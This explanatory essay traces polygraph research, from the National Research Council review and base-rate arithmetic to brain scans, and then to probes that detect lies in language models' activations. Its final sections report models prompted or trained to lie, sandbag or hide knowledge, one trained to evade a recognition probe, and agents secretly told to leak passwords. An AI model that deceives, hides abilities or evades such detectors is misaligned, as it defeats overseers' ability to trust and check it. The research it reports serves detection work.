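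The National Research Council advises the US government on science. The statistician Stephen Fienberg chaired its polygraph committee, and Paul Stern directed the committee's staff. *In Search of the Magic Lasso* (Fienberg and Stern, 2005) explains that Congress wanted to know how well the polygraph separates lies from truth in different settings, including when people try to defeat it. The title refers to Wonder Woman's lasso, which makes people tell the truth. William Marston created the Wonder Woman comics after the courts had rejected his lie detector.

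### Which studies the committee accepted

The committee collected 217 reports describing 194 separate studies. To qualify, a study had to describe its procedure well enough for others to repeat it, include both guilty and innocent people, and establish who was guilty without relying on the polygraph. The people scoring the charts could not know who was guilty. Experimenters also had to assign volunteers to guilt or innocence in a sound way, usually at random, and report enough results for the committee to calculate accuracy. The committee relaxed these criteria for six studies that were especially relevant or whose methods would have been hard to improve in the field.

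Two committee members graded each promising study from 1 (best) to 5, according to an appendix by the National Research Council. They gave one grade for the soundness of its method and another for its relevance to real polygraph testing. Of the 57 studies the committee found usable, only 18 percent averaged 2 or better for method and only 9 percent for relevance. Most fell below the standard that federal science agencies usually require to fund research.

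All 57 studies concerned specific incidents, typically a mock theft staged by the experimenter. In four of them, after the staged incident, the examiner asked the general questions used in screening. No study of acceptable quality had followed a real screening programme, although Congress most wanted to know about screening.

### Accuracy in the laboratory and in police files

The laboratory studies supplied 52 sets of data, covering 3,099 examinations. The median accuracy index was 0.86, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.81 and 0.91. If half of those tested are lying and the cut-off treats both kinds of error alike, an index of 0.86 means that about 78 percent of verdicts are correct. That is far better than chance and well above the 54 percent that unaided judges manage.

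Results varied widely between studies. When examiners set a cut-off that failed about 10 percent of the truthful volunteers, they caught from 43 to 100 percent of the liars. The National Research Council found that the size, date, quality and funding of the studies did not explain the variation. Concealed information tests did slightly better than comparison question tests (median accuracy scores of 0.88 and 0.85), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

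Seven studies used polygraph charts from real criminal cases, 582 tests in all. Their accuracy indexes ranged from 0.71 to nearly 1.0, with a median of 0.89. The committee thought these figures overstated the test's accuracy, though a polygraph examiner might reasonably take them as proof that it works at least as well on real suspects, who have more to lose, as it does on students.

The main reason is that confessions distort these studies, just as they make examiners overrate their own skill. Suppose 100 guilty suspects take the test and 70 fail. The examiner questions those 70, and 35 confess. He sends home the 30 who passed, and nobody learns they were guilty. A researcher who later studies the confirmed cases will find 35 guilty people, all of whom failed the test. He will report that the polygraph detected 100 percent of the guilty, when the true figure was 70 percent.

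Examiners in real cases also know something about the evidence before they start. An examiner who expects a suspect to be guilty may question him more harshly, and the harsh questioning could itself produce the reactions he expects. Medical researchers have seen a similar problem with new diagnostic tests, which seldom perform as well in ordinary clinics as in the first trials.

Laboratory studies have their own weaknesses, since a student who fails a test about a mock theft faces no serious consequences. Defenders of the polygraph argue that these studies must understate its accuracy because liars react more strongly when they have something to lose. But innocent people also react more strongly when a false accusation could ruin them. The committee found only one laboratory study in which failing could have affected the volunteers' lives outside the experiment, and that study was too small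 to help. The committee concluded that both kinds of study probably overstate the polygraph's accuracy in criminal investigations, though it could not estimate by how much.

### Why screening is probably less accurate

In a criminal case, an examiner can ask about a specific act, such as whether the suspect took the file home yesterday. A screening examiner has to ask a more general question, like "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" An employee who once complained to his wife about a project may not know whether the honest answer is yes. Two employees who aren't spies and have done the same trivial thing can therefore differ in their answers and reactions. General questions also resemble the comparison questions, as they did in Reid's tests of job applicants.

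The few studies that imitated screening did not reassure the committee. In one 1989 experiment, examiners missed 66 percent of the guilty. The Defense Department's polygraph school reported a much better accuracy index, 0.90, for the format that DOE used. But the school had told its guilty volunteers to confess as soon as an examiner confronted them. If a volunteer failed and did not confess, the examiner knew the result was probably wrong and could look for an innocent explanation that would justify dropping that person from the study. Nobody looked for reasons to drop the guilty volunteers whom examiners had caught, and this one-sided search made the false positive rate look lower than it was.

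The only study of real screening covered 769 applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport in the mid-1990s. Examiners asked about convictions, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use, and their judgments had an accuracy index of 0.81. The study did not meet the committee's standards. It also dealt with past events that leave records, which are easier to examine than an intention to betray the country.

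In some of these studies, examiners who correctly sensed that a volunteer was lying often could not tell which answer was the lie. An examiner who presses an employee about the wrong question may hear an embarrassing but harmless admission, decide that it explains the polygraph chart, and end the interview without reaching the serious matter.

The committee concluded that polygraph screening is almost certainly less accurate than a specific-incident test in the field, and gave no figure for it.

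### Ten spies and five thousand criminals

The committee then assumed that the polygraph was more accurate than anyone had reason to expect, with an accuracy index of 0.90, and imagined testing two groups of 10,000 people. One group is government employees, ten of whom are spies, and the other is criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty. *The Limits of the Polygraph*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology* that draws on the committee's work, sets out both cases. The table gives the results for a strict cut-off that catches 80 percent of liars and a lenient one that fails fewer than half a percent of honest people.

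| Who takes the test | Cut-off | Guilty who fail | Guilty who pass | Innocent who fail | Share of failures who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies | Strict | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 99.5% |
| 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies | Lenient | 2 | 8 | 39 | 95% |
| 10,000 suspects, 5,000 of them guilty | Strict | 4,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 17% |
| 10,000 suspects, 5,000 of them guilty | Lenient | 1,000 | 4,000 | 19 | 2% |

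Under the strict cut-off, an agency would have to investigate 1,606 employees to find eight spies, and the charts would not show which eight. The lenient cut-off clears nearly all the loyal staff, but also eight of the ten spies. It still classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, but passing everyone without a test would classify about 99.9 percent correctly.

The committee calculated the 1,598 innocent failures by modelling liars' scores and truth-tellers' scores as two bell curves of the same width. An accuracy index of 0.90 puts the centres of the curves about 1.8 standard deviations apart, a standard deviation being the usual measure of a curve's spread. To catch 80 percent of the liars, the examiner has to set the cut-off about 0.8 standard deviations below the liars' average. That is only about 1 standard deviation above the truth-tellers' average, and roughly one truth-teller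 in six scores higher.

### The false positive index

The number of innocent people a test flags for each guilty person it catches is the false positive index, the ratio that the Office of Technology Assessment had calculated twenty years earlier. It depends on two fractions:

False positive index = (false positive rate ÷ sensitivity) × (number of innocent people ÷ number of guilty people)

For the employees and the strict cut-off, the first fraction is 0.16 divided by 0.80, or 0.2. The second is 9,990 divided by 10, or 999, so the test flags about 200 innocent people for each spy it flags. For the criminal suspects, the first fraction is still 0.2 but the second is 1, so the test flags only one innocent person for every five guilty ones. The test is equally accurate in both groups, so the thousandfold difference comes entirely from the proportion of guilty people in each.

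How much a single failed test should count against someone also depends on how many of the people tested are guilty. The National Research Council considered a less accurate polygraph, with an index of 0.80, and a cut-off that catches half of all liars. When half the people tested are guilty, someone who fails has an 81 percent chance of being guilty. When one in 1,000 is guilty, the chance is 0.4 percent. A detective who has learned from experience to trust the polygraph could therefore be right to rely on it with suspects but badly wrong to rely on it when screening civil servants.

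One might hope to solve this by building a better test. Using the committee's bell curves, it is possible to work out how much better the test would need to be if one person in 1,000 were a spy:

| Accuracy index | Innocent people flagged per spy caught, catching 80% of spies | Innocent people flagged per spy caught, catching 50% of spies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | about 450 | about 230 |
| 0.90 | about 200 | about 70 |
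| 0.95 | about 85 | about 20 |
| 0.99 | about 9 | about 1 |

A test with an index of 0.99 would be very useful, because an agency could reasonably investigate nine innocent employees to catch one spy. Polygraph research has not consistently shown accuracy close to that level. The committee warned against taking its model's figures literally, since real scores may not follow neat curves, but it doubted that any realistic alternative would change their general size. The figures in the bottom row are the least reliable because they depend on the few honest people with unusually high scores, and a study with 48 volunteers includes hardly any of them.

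Nobody knows the base rate of spying either. The committee thought it was almost certainly far below 1 percent in the security agencies, even if there were ten times as many major spies as the newspapers had reported. If the rate were one in 10,000, the numbers in the table would be ten times larger.

### What a pass is worth

Very few employees failed, which suggests that agencies had noticed that strict tests would flag too many of their own people. The Defense Department reported 8,784 counterintelligence examinations, in which 290 people, about 3 percent, reacted significantly or volunteered something of substance. After Robert Hanssen's arrest, the FBI tested about 700 of its staff, and its director said in April 2002 that fewer than 1 percent still had unresolved results.

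Such low rates are good for morale but imply that the cut-off is lenient. Even at the median accuracy index of 0.86 from laboratory studies, a test that flags only 3 percent of honest people would catch roughly a third of liars. The committee thought that if the FBI had tested Hanssen three times in fifteen years under its new programme, he would probably have passed for long enough to do serious damage. If he had failed, so would many of his colleagues, most of them innocent.

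Counterintelligence officials told the committee that someone who passes is "cleared" of suspicion, but in the example with ten spies, a pass changes little. Before the test, any given employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy. A pass on the strict test lowers that to about 1 in 4,200. A pass on the lenient test lowers it only to about 1 in 1,250, so the agency learns almost nothing. Nearly everyone who passes is loyal because nearly all employees were loyal before the test.

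The committee worried about false reassurance at least as much as about false accusations. An agency that believes its polygraph has cleared everyone may stop checking bank accounts or asking why someone is copying files he does not need, and those checks might have found a spy. The committee also warned that some people can learn to alter the reactions the polygraph records, and that trained spies have the most reason to learn.

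Two other commissions had made recommendations about polygraph testing in 2002. A commission on DOE's laboratories, chaired by the former defence official John Hamre, wanted fewer tests and better safeguards of other kinds. William Webster's commission on FBI security wanted the bureau to test more people, but said that nobody should be penalised for a failed polygraph alone. It had learned that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved cases, some of which left officers effectively suspended for years. It also argued that testing only people in the most sensitive posts would minimise the risk of false positives. The National Research Council committee pointed out that testing fewer people reduces the total number of false accusations, but each person tested is still as likely to be falsely accused, and a failed test is still as likely to be wrong.

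When a medical screening test gives a suspicious result, doctors can follow it with a more accurate test that would be too expensive or unpleasant to give to everyone. Polygraph examiners have no such test. An agency can investigate the people who fail, but an investigation may miss a careful spy and cannot prove that an employee is loyal. The committee advised that if agencies used polygraph screening at all, they should treat a failure only as a reason to investigate further. It said that the test gave DOE "an unacceptable choice" between accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many threats.

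### Fear, deterrence and admissions

The committee thought the theory linking lies to fear and bodily arousal was weak, and researchers had not seriously tried to show that the polygraph measures what examiners think it measures. The field had gained little from a century of progress in psychology and physiology, so the committee expected only small improvements from better machines or computer scoring.

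A weak theory also makes it hard to know which groups a polygraph test will be unfair to. Experiments on social stigma suggested that people who expect others to look down on them may show the same bodily reactions as liars. In one set of 1,141 training examinations at the Defense Department's polygraph school, false positives were significantly more common among the 81 truthful African Americans than among the 320 truthful white people. Nobody had published a report on these examinations, and a separate study of 375 tests found no reliable difference, so the question remained open.

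The National Research Council committee accepted that even an inaccurate polygraph may deter misconduct and draw out admissions, as it seemed to at Oak Ridge. The committee called this effect "utility" and distinguished it from accuracy. It knew of no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with a dummy they believe is real.

The committee suggested that an agency could test the polygraph by connecting some employees to a working machine and others to one that showed a different person's readings. Neither the employees nor the examiners would know which machine was real. The agency would file the results without acting on them, and later compare them with independent evidence of who had broken the rules. The committee found no such experiment in the polygraph literature. It understood why agencies might refuse, since managers who trust the polygraph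 would feel they were ignoring warnings about real spies.

Using the polygraph as a deterrent also gives an agency a reason to exaggerate its accuracy in public, because potential spies fear the test more if they think it works. But the agency's own security officers hear the same claims, and many of the officers the committee met believed that the polygraph would find most of the spies in their organisations.

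### How the government and the examiners replied

DOE first proposed to keep its programme much as it was, but in September 2003 its deputy secretary, Kyle McSlarrow, cited the review and recommended compulsory screening only for people with regular access to the most sensitive secrets. According to the Congressional Research Service, this would cut the number who might have to take the test from more than 20,000 to about 4,500. DOE ended general screening, in which staff were tested without a specific cause, under a rule that took effect in 2006. The CIA, the NSA and the FBI continued screening.

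Polygraph examiners thought the Research Council's committee had been too pessimistic. In 2011 a committee of the American Polygraph Association pooled studies of the techniques that it considered validated. It found that 87 percent of decisions were correct overall, with 89 percent correct for tests about a single incident and 85 percent for tests that cover several separate matters, as screening tests usually do. These percentages exclude inconclusive results, which were about one test in eight. Shaw (2011) introduced the findings to the association's members as a literature summary, not as its official policy.

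Charles Honts and two colleagues published a larger analysis in 2021 that combined 138 datasets on the comparison question test. They found a strong average correlation of 0.69 between the test's outcomes and the truth, even with inconclusive results included. The test was more accurate when the people taking it had more at stake, which supports the examiners' view that laboratory studies understate its accuracy. Honts and his colleagues also calculated that the test gives an investigator more information than an unaided human judge does at almost any base rate.

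The psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2019, after reviewing the research published since 2003. They judged that the quality of the research had hardly improved and that the committee's main conclusions still held. In their view, the comparison question test does better than chance, but its true error rate is still unknown. They also rejected the claim that the committee's figures support an accuracy of 90 percent. That claim depends partly on mistaking an accuracy index of 0.86 or 0.89 for a percentage of correct verdicts.

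The two sides disagree mainly about ground truth. An analysis of 138 datasets is more precise than one of 57, but if many field studies rely on confessions that the polygraph helped to produce, adding more of them repeats the error. Honts and his colleagues have a stronger case that the test beats unaided judgment, which the committee had not denied.

For screening, it matters little who is right about the polygraph's accuracy. Suppose the association's figure of 85 percent applies equally to spies and to loyal employees. If one employee in 1,000 is a spy, examiners will still flag about 176 loyal employees for every spy they catch. The association could use the 85 percent figure to defend the polygraph in a burglary case, but that accuracy is not much help to a security officer with 10,000 people to check.

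### Looking at the brain instead

In 2003 the committee thought measuring brain activity had more promise in theory than measuring sweat, because the brain is where a person decides to lie. But the research was still early, and the committee could not tell whether the method would ever work in practice.

The best-known method uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as brain regions become more or less active. Someone who lies usually has to hold back the true answer and produce another, and in many experiments regions near the front of the brain were more active when volunteers did this. In a 2005 study by Andrew Kozel and colleagues, volunteers took either a ring or a watch from a drawer and then denied taking either. The researchers correctly identified the object for 28 of 31 people, or 90 percent.

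That experiment made the task easy because everyone had taken something, so the researchers only had to decide which of two denials was the lie. Kozel's group later included people who had done nothing. The scans flagged all the volunteers who had committed a mock act of sabotage, but also about two thirds of those who had not. An error rate that high among innocent people makes the test useless for screening, even if it catches everyone who is guilty.

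Companies began selling brain scans before researchers had solved this problem. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist in Tennessee, faced charges that his businesses had overbilled Medicare and other health programmes. In 2009 he hired Steven Laken, who ran a company called Cephos, to scan him while he answered questions about the billing. Semrau passed one set of questions and failed another. Laken blamed tiredness, repeated the scan for the set Semrau had failed, and reported that this time he was telling the truth. The prosecutors learned of the scans only afterwards.

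Since 1993 federal judges have had to examine for themselves whether expert evidence is reliable, rather than rely only on the general acceptance test from the Frye case, as Issues in Science and Technology explains. They can also exclude evidence that would mislead a jury. In *United States v. Semrau* the trial court excluded the scans, and the jury convicted Semrau of three counts of fraud. An appeals court upheld the exclusion in 2012. It said that nobody knew the method's error rate outside the laboratory and that Laken's way of testing Semrau differed from the published studies. Semrau was also in his sixties, older than the volunteers used to develop the method. Laken conceded that he could not say whether any particular answer was true, only that Semrau was truthful overall.

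Semrau's case closely resembled Frye's. An fMRI scanner records far more about a person than a blood pressure cuff, but Laken still had to infer a lie from a pattern of brain activity that other kinds of mental effort can also produce.

### The leak inquiries of 2025 and 2026

The US government has recently used polygraph tests to look for officials who talk to journalists. In March 2025 the chief of staff to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a leak investigation that could include polygraph tests, and the Department of Homeland Security began testing its own employees around the same time. That July, the New York Times reported that FBI examiners had asked some senior staff whether they had ever said anything negative about the bureau's director, Kash Patel. In October the Washington Post described a draft Pentagon plan for random tests in offices with more than 5,000 people.

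In August 2026 the Pentagon gave polygraph tests to members of the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officer. Press reports put the number tested at about 50. Schneid (2026) reported in *What the Pentagon’s Sweeping Polygraph Hunt Has Revealed* that officials were looking for a leaker, and saw the tests as a sign of how far the department would go to stop unauthorised disclosures.

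These programmes differ in how much a test could reveal. Random tests of thousands of employees are screening, with all the problems the committee described. Asking people whether they have criticised their boss is a 1940s-style loyalty test, and the answer has no clear connection with leaking. The Joint Staff tests were closer to a specific-incident test, because someone had disclosed information, only a limited number of people could have done it, and an examiner could ask each of them a definite question about it.

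The base rate is also much better. If one of 50 people leaked the information, the rate is 2 percent, twenty times the rate in the committee's example of ten spies among 10,000 employees. It is still lower than in most criminal investigations, where the committee put it above 10 percent. The committee called cases in between "focused screening" and gave the example of searching for al-Qaeda members among prisoners captured in Afghanistan.

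Suppose the polygraph had an accuracy index of 0.90 and the examiners used the strict cut-off. About eight innocent people would fail, and the leaker would have a four in five chance of failing. Anyone who failed would have about a 9 percent chance of being the leaker. That could help investigators decide whose phone records to examine first, but would be a very poor reason to end a career. With the lenient cut-off, someone who failed would have about a 50 percent chance of being the leaker, but the leaker would probably pass.

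On a strict test, the chance that 50 innocent people would all pass is about 1 in 6,000. If all 50 people passed, that would therefore suggest that the examiners had used a lenient cut-off or accepted innocent explanations for the reactions they saw. The public might still conclude that none of the 50 was the leaker.

On a lenient test, 50 innocent people would all pass about 82 percent of the time. If one of the 50 were the leaker, they would all pass about 66 percent of the time. If everyone passed, an investigator who had thought there was an even chance that the leaker was in the group should lower his estimate only to about 45 percent. These figures assume a better polygraph than the committee thought realistic, so the true change would probably be smaller.

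Passing the test would not reveal much about anyone's loyalty either. The examiner asks about one disclosure, so someone who has leaked other things or plans to leak next month could truthfully deny making it. A person who did leak may have meant no harm to the country, and may even have thought he was protecting it.

Investigators could learn more from a concealed information test if they knew details of the leak that the press had not reported, such as which copy of a document the journalist saw or where the journalist and the source met.

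## Reading lies from a model's activations, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022, several groups have used probes to look for signs of lying in language models' activations. A model produces thousands of activations for every word it processes, far more than the few bodily signals a polygraph examiner has.

### How a probe works

Researchers first collect honest and dishonest statements from the model that are otherwise as similar as possible. For example, they might ask it which country a city is in, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie. They record the activations at one layer while the model produces each answer, and label each recording as honest or dishonest.

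Researchers build the simplest probe by subtracting the average honest recording from the average dishonest one. Suppose each recording held two numbers instead of thousands. If the honest recordings average 2 and 1, and the dishonest ones average 5 and 3, the difference is 3 and 2. Researchers call this a direction, because it points from the honest recordings towards the dishonest ones. To score a new answer, they multiply its first activation by 3 and its second by 2, then add the results. The average honest answer scores 8 and the average dishonest one scores 21. An answer with activations of 4 and 3 scores 18, which is closer to the dishonest average, so it looks more like a lie. Other linear probes choose the multipliers by a statistical fit but score answers in the same way.

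To set a cut-off, the researchers often run the probe on ordinary, presumably honest responses and choose the score that only 1 percent of them exceed. The false positive rate will then be about 1 percent, as long as later responses resemble the ordinary ones.

Reading lies from activations assumes that something similar happens inside the model whenever it lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares this to the assumption behind interrogation, which works, to the extent that it does, because liars are more likely to be stressed. The paper also describes an extreme case in which the assumption about models fails. A program that looked up a stored answer to every possible question could give many false answers, but nothing in its workings would distinguish them from the true ones.

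### The early probes and a corrected result

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find what a model knows without telling the probe which statements were true. They turned each question into two statements, one answering yes and the other no, and fitted a probe to give the two statements probabilities that added up to about 1, with one clearly higher than the other. Many features of a statement other than its truth also fit this pattern. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the method could learn to detect an irrelevant word they had added to some of the statements.

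In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, returned to using labelled examples. They trained a probe on the activations of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as it processed simple factual statements under instructions to be honest or to deceive. They then tested the probe on quite different material, including a scenario in which the model plays a trading bot that has used inside information and has to answer to its boss. They reported that the probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive responses while flagging 1 percent of ordinary ones.

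Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), three researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, later tried to reproduce this result. In *Did you lie?*, they could match the reported figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe judges a response by its average score over all the words in it, so the cut-off should have been the average that 1 percent of ordinary responses exceed. The code instead pooled the words from all the responses and used the score that 1 percent of those words exceeded. Correcting the cut-off reduced the share of lies caught in a set of role-playing scenarios from 96 to 73.2 percent, so the original cut-off must have been too low and flagged more than 1 percent of ordinary responses.

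A detection rate of 73.2 percent is still high for such a strict cut-off. A polygraph with an accuracy index of 0.90 would catch only about 30 percent of liars at the same false positive rate, based on the National Research Council's bell curves. But Goldowsky-Dill's group had warned that cut-offs were unstable and that small choices, such as which layer to read, could greatly change how many lies the probe caught.

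It is also hard to know what a probe has learned to detect. If every dishonest example follows an instruction to deceive, the probe may detect the instruction instead of the lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) proposes a probe designed to avoid such cues and trained on elementary facts, such as chemical symbols. It also describes another of the Apollo group's probes, built from the activations for "Yes" and "No" as answers to the question "Are you being deceptive?" The group reversed the direction expected to indicate deception because the reversed version gave better results. Polygraph examiners similarly had a measurement that performed better than chance but only a weak theory of why it worked.

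### What counts as a lie

Psychologists who stage the theft of a ring to test a polygraph know who took it because they told him to. Researchers can also get a model to say something false, but they may not know whether it believes otherwise. Smith and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, argue that nobody yet has the clearly labelled examples needed to test a deception detector. They hold that a model believes a claim to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by assuming it does.

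Some false statements may be reflexes. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining gets it outside. A poker player bluffs because of what he expects his opponent to think. Researchers have trained models to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, and such a model is probably more like the dog. To tell the difference, an experimenter has to change what the person being misled seems to know and see whether the behaviour changes. A dog that keeps whining at an obviously sceptical owner is probably acting out of habit.

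Other false statements are part of a role. In one scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions in which it snapped to attention and kept its face calm. The test would count the reply as dishonest, but it reads more like fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A model playing a role, like an actor on stage, may not be trying to fool anyone, so even a perfect detector of deceptive intent might find nothing.

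Instructions can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and then had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. After the MASK scenarios, by contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity. They concluded that Gemini probably believed it was Qwen, in which case its answer was honest but mistaken.

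A fourth example shows how easily answers can be mislabelled as lies. Researchers asked models a biology question, said that the right answer would help them to build a weapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. They counted a wrong letter as a lie if the model answered correctly when they didn't mention a weapon. Google's Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter but added that its answer was "a deliberate attempt to disrupt your stated goal", so it was hardly hiding what it had done. Some answers labelled as lies may also have been correct, because the official answers were unreliable. When Cooney and colleagues used another model to check a version of this test, it disputed the official answer in 34 percent of the cases labelled as lies and 13 percent of those labelled honest.

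The usual ways of labelling a model's statements as lies only partly work. Researchers can look for any statement the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose, but they still have to establish what the model believes. They can use cases where the model writes in its chain of thought that it intends to deceive, but a probe that does well on those cases may be detecting the written plan and could miss a model that never writes one. They can also train a belief into a model, but they have to check whether the training worked, and they can't rely on asking a model that was trained to hide the belief.

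People who study animals can usually assume that an animal wants food, safety or a mate, and infer what it believes from what it does. Inferring a chatbot's beliefs is harder because researchers are unsure what it wants, if anything, and in an ordinary conversation it only produces text. Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that take actions, because a model's actions can contradict its statements.

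They object that nobody can currently check whether probes trained on simple lies will work on strategic ones. They don't claim that the probes will fail, but a developer who wants to delay a product because of a probe's warning will need evidence that the probe works.

### Thirteen models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues tried to build better examples. They surveyed seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The creators of one family of models trained to underperform on tests had written that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (deliberately hiding an ability).

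In the first part of the Institute's two-part study, researchers prompted 31 models to lie. The models, which anyone can download, had between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Each model answered trivia questions under one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that led it to lie through direct instructions, pressure or role-play. The researchers used only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to maintain the lie if challenged.

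In the second part, they trained models to lie. They wrote secret instructions for seven kinds of hidden behaviour, collected a model's responses under those instructions, and trained the model to give such responses without seeing the instructions. They did this with two closely related versions of Qwen, which produced fourteen models. They dropped one because it did not lie consistently enough, which left thirteen.

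One organism assumed that every user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it wrote *je suis allée*, the feminine form. The researchers used indirect tasks like this to check that the belief had spread beyond the training examples. The gender organisms acted on the belief in 60 percent of such tasks for the older version of Qwen and 78 percent for the newer one. Organisms trained to underperform in maths reasoned about doing so on 94 percent of new maths questions. The researchers kept only lies where the chain of thought revealed the hidden belief.

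They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies that a detector flags and the share of honest answers that it passes. Guessing scores 0.50. The table compares three detectors by their median scores on lies that the researchers prompted and on lies that they trained into the same models.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | Accuracy index, told to lie | Accuracy index, trained to lie |
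|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe follows Goldowsky-Dill's method. The Did-You-Lie probe, which the Institute developed, reads the activations as the model answers yes or no to the question "did you lie in the last message?" The third detector uses no activations and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans towards each answer to 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the lie. A fourth detector, another model that reads the chain of thought, scored 0.82 on the trained organisms, but the researchers had selected lies that showed up in the chain of thought.

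The cut-off explains part of the collapse. The Apollo probe's accuracy index fell to 0.75, so it still tended to score lies above honest answers. But the researchers had set its cut-off on ordinary responses, and few of the organisms' lies scored above it. If the probe flagged 1 percent of honest answers, as they intended, its balanced accuracy of 0.52 means it caught only about 5 percent of the lies. On the same assumption, the Did-You-Lie probe caught about 31 percent.

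The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions failed on this kind of lie even when the model had not been trained to lie. When the researchers simply prompted an ordinary model with the secret instructions about the user's gender, both methods still scored about 0.50. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, so training probably caused its lower score on the trained model.

Given these results, Cooney and colleagues think it plausible that a lie detector could be one of several tools in an audit, where a moderately reliable warning is useful even if it responds to misbehaviour in general. They think detectors are far from being able to support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has a certain goal, with at least 95 percent probability".

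Their most encouraging finding was that all the detectors worked better on more capable models. The correlation between a detector's performance and a general index of model ability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. But they measured this only on models told to lie, and even then the best probe on GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models, reached only 0.91.

The thirteen organisms may be easier to catch than a model that had developed a hidden goal on its own. The researchers did not train any of them to evade the detectors, and they could include a model only if they had some way to show that it was lying. The test set therefore leaves out any model whose lies nobody can detect, just as Katherine Herbig's database leaves out spies who were never caught.

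### Testing a model for knowledge

Lykken's concealed information test looked for signs that a suspect recognised a detail of the crime, rather than signs that he was lying. Dingeto's *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (September 2026) applied the same idea to activations. The method shows a model a multiple-choice question and tries to read from its activations which option it recognises as correct, even if it gives a different answer.

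The first step is to find a direction that represents recognition, using questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each question, Dingeto records the activations at the last word of every option. He then calculates:

Recognition direction = average over questions of (activations for the correct option − average activations for the wrong options)

To test the model on a new question, he scores each option:

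Score = sum of (each activation for the option × the matching number in the recognition direction)

The model apparently recognises the option with the highest score. Because the method compares options within a single question, it is less likely to be misled by a feature of the whole text, the weakness Farquhar's group found in Burns and colleagues' approach. It also needs very little data. In one model, a direction based on ten known questions identified the concealed answer 82 percent of the time.

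Dingeto told eight models from five families to give wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. His method recovered the right answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, where guessing would score 0.25. On questions the models could not answer correctly, it scored only 0.28 to 0.40. The method also worked on some models that other researchers had trained to hide their knowledge, with scores of 0.90 and 0.93.

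The test can help show whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge or is only withholding it. Developers sometimes use a technique called unlearning to remove such knowledge. After Dingeto applied one form of it to a model, recognition of the answers fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the method's score of 0.35 on questions the model had never known. To check whether the direction affects what the model does, he also added it to the activations for a wrong option. The model then chose that option 18.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for random directions of the same size.

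In the test where examiners read an embezzler a list of amounts, one amount always draws the strongest reaction. Dingeto's method likewise always gives one option the highest score, even when the model has not learned the answer. To detect concealment, he therefore measures how far that score exceeds the score of the answer the model gave. Detecting concealment is harder than recovering an answer that the model is known to have learned. The check distinguished hidden answers from unlearned ones with an accuracy index of 0.72 in one model that he trained to hide answers, and 0.85 and 0.89 in the two that others had trained.

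A model can also learn to defeat the method. Dingeto trained one to keep its knowledge but hide the signs of recognition, and the score fell to 0.34, about the same as for unknown questions. He presents the method as a check on models that nobody has trained to evade it.

Even without evasion, the method detects knowledge, not aims. It needs a question with a list of possible answers, one of them correct. An auditor using it to look for a hidden goal would first have to think of that goal to include it in the list.

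### A probe trained on 163,016 transcripts

In October 2026, the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI published a much more favourable result in *Telling FIBS*. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier probes had failed partly because they learned from too few kinds of lie. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts contain a statement that the model should know to be false.

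To get around the ground-truth problem, the researchers trained a probe on lies that anyone could identify from the transcript. Most of the examples add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to an existing conversation. If the earlier answer was wrong, a reply of "Yes" is false, whichever model wrote it. The researchers then tested whether the probe could detect lies that nobody could identify from the text alone.

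FAR.AI also built larger probes. Most earlier probes read a single layer, but its most flexible design, the axial probe, is a small neural network that reads six layers and all the words of the final exchange.

The researchers also tested their probes on AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools. They secretly instructed some agents to do something harmful alongside the user's task, such as leaking passwords. Across 14 simulated workplaces, the best probe had an accuracy index of 0.987 at telling harmful steps from harmless ones, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agents' actions without their reasoning. The difference was larger at a strict cut-off that flagged 1 percent of harmless steps. There, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of one large agent's harmful steps than a monitor based on the model Kimi K3. These agents were following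 secret instructions, however, so the result is comparable to the Institute's first experiment, in which models lied because someone had told them to.

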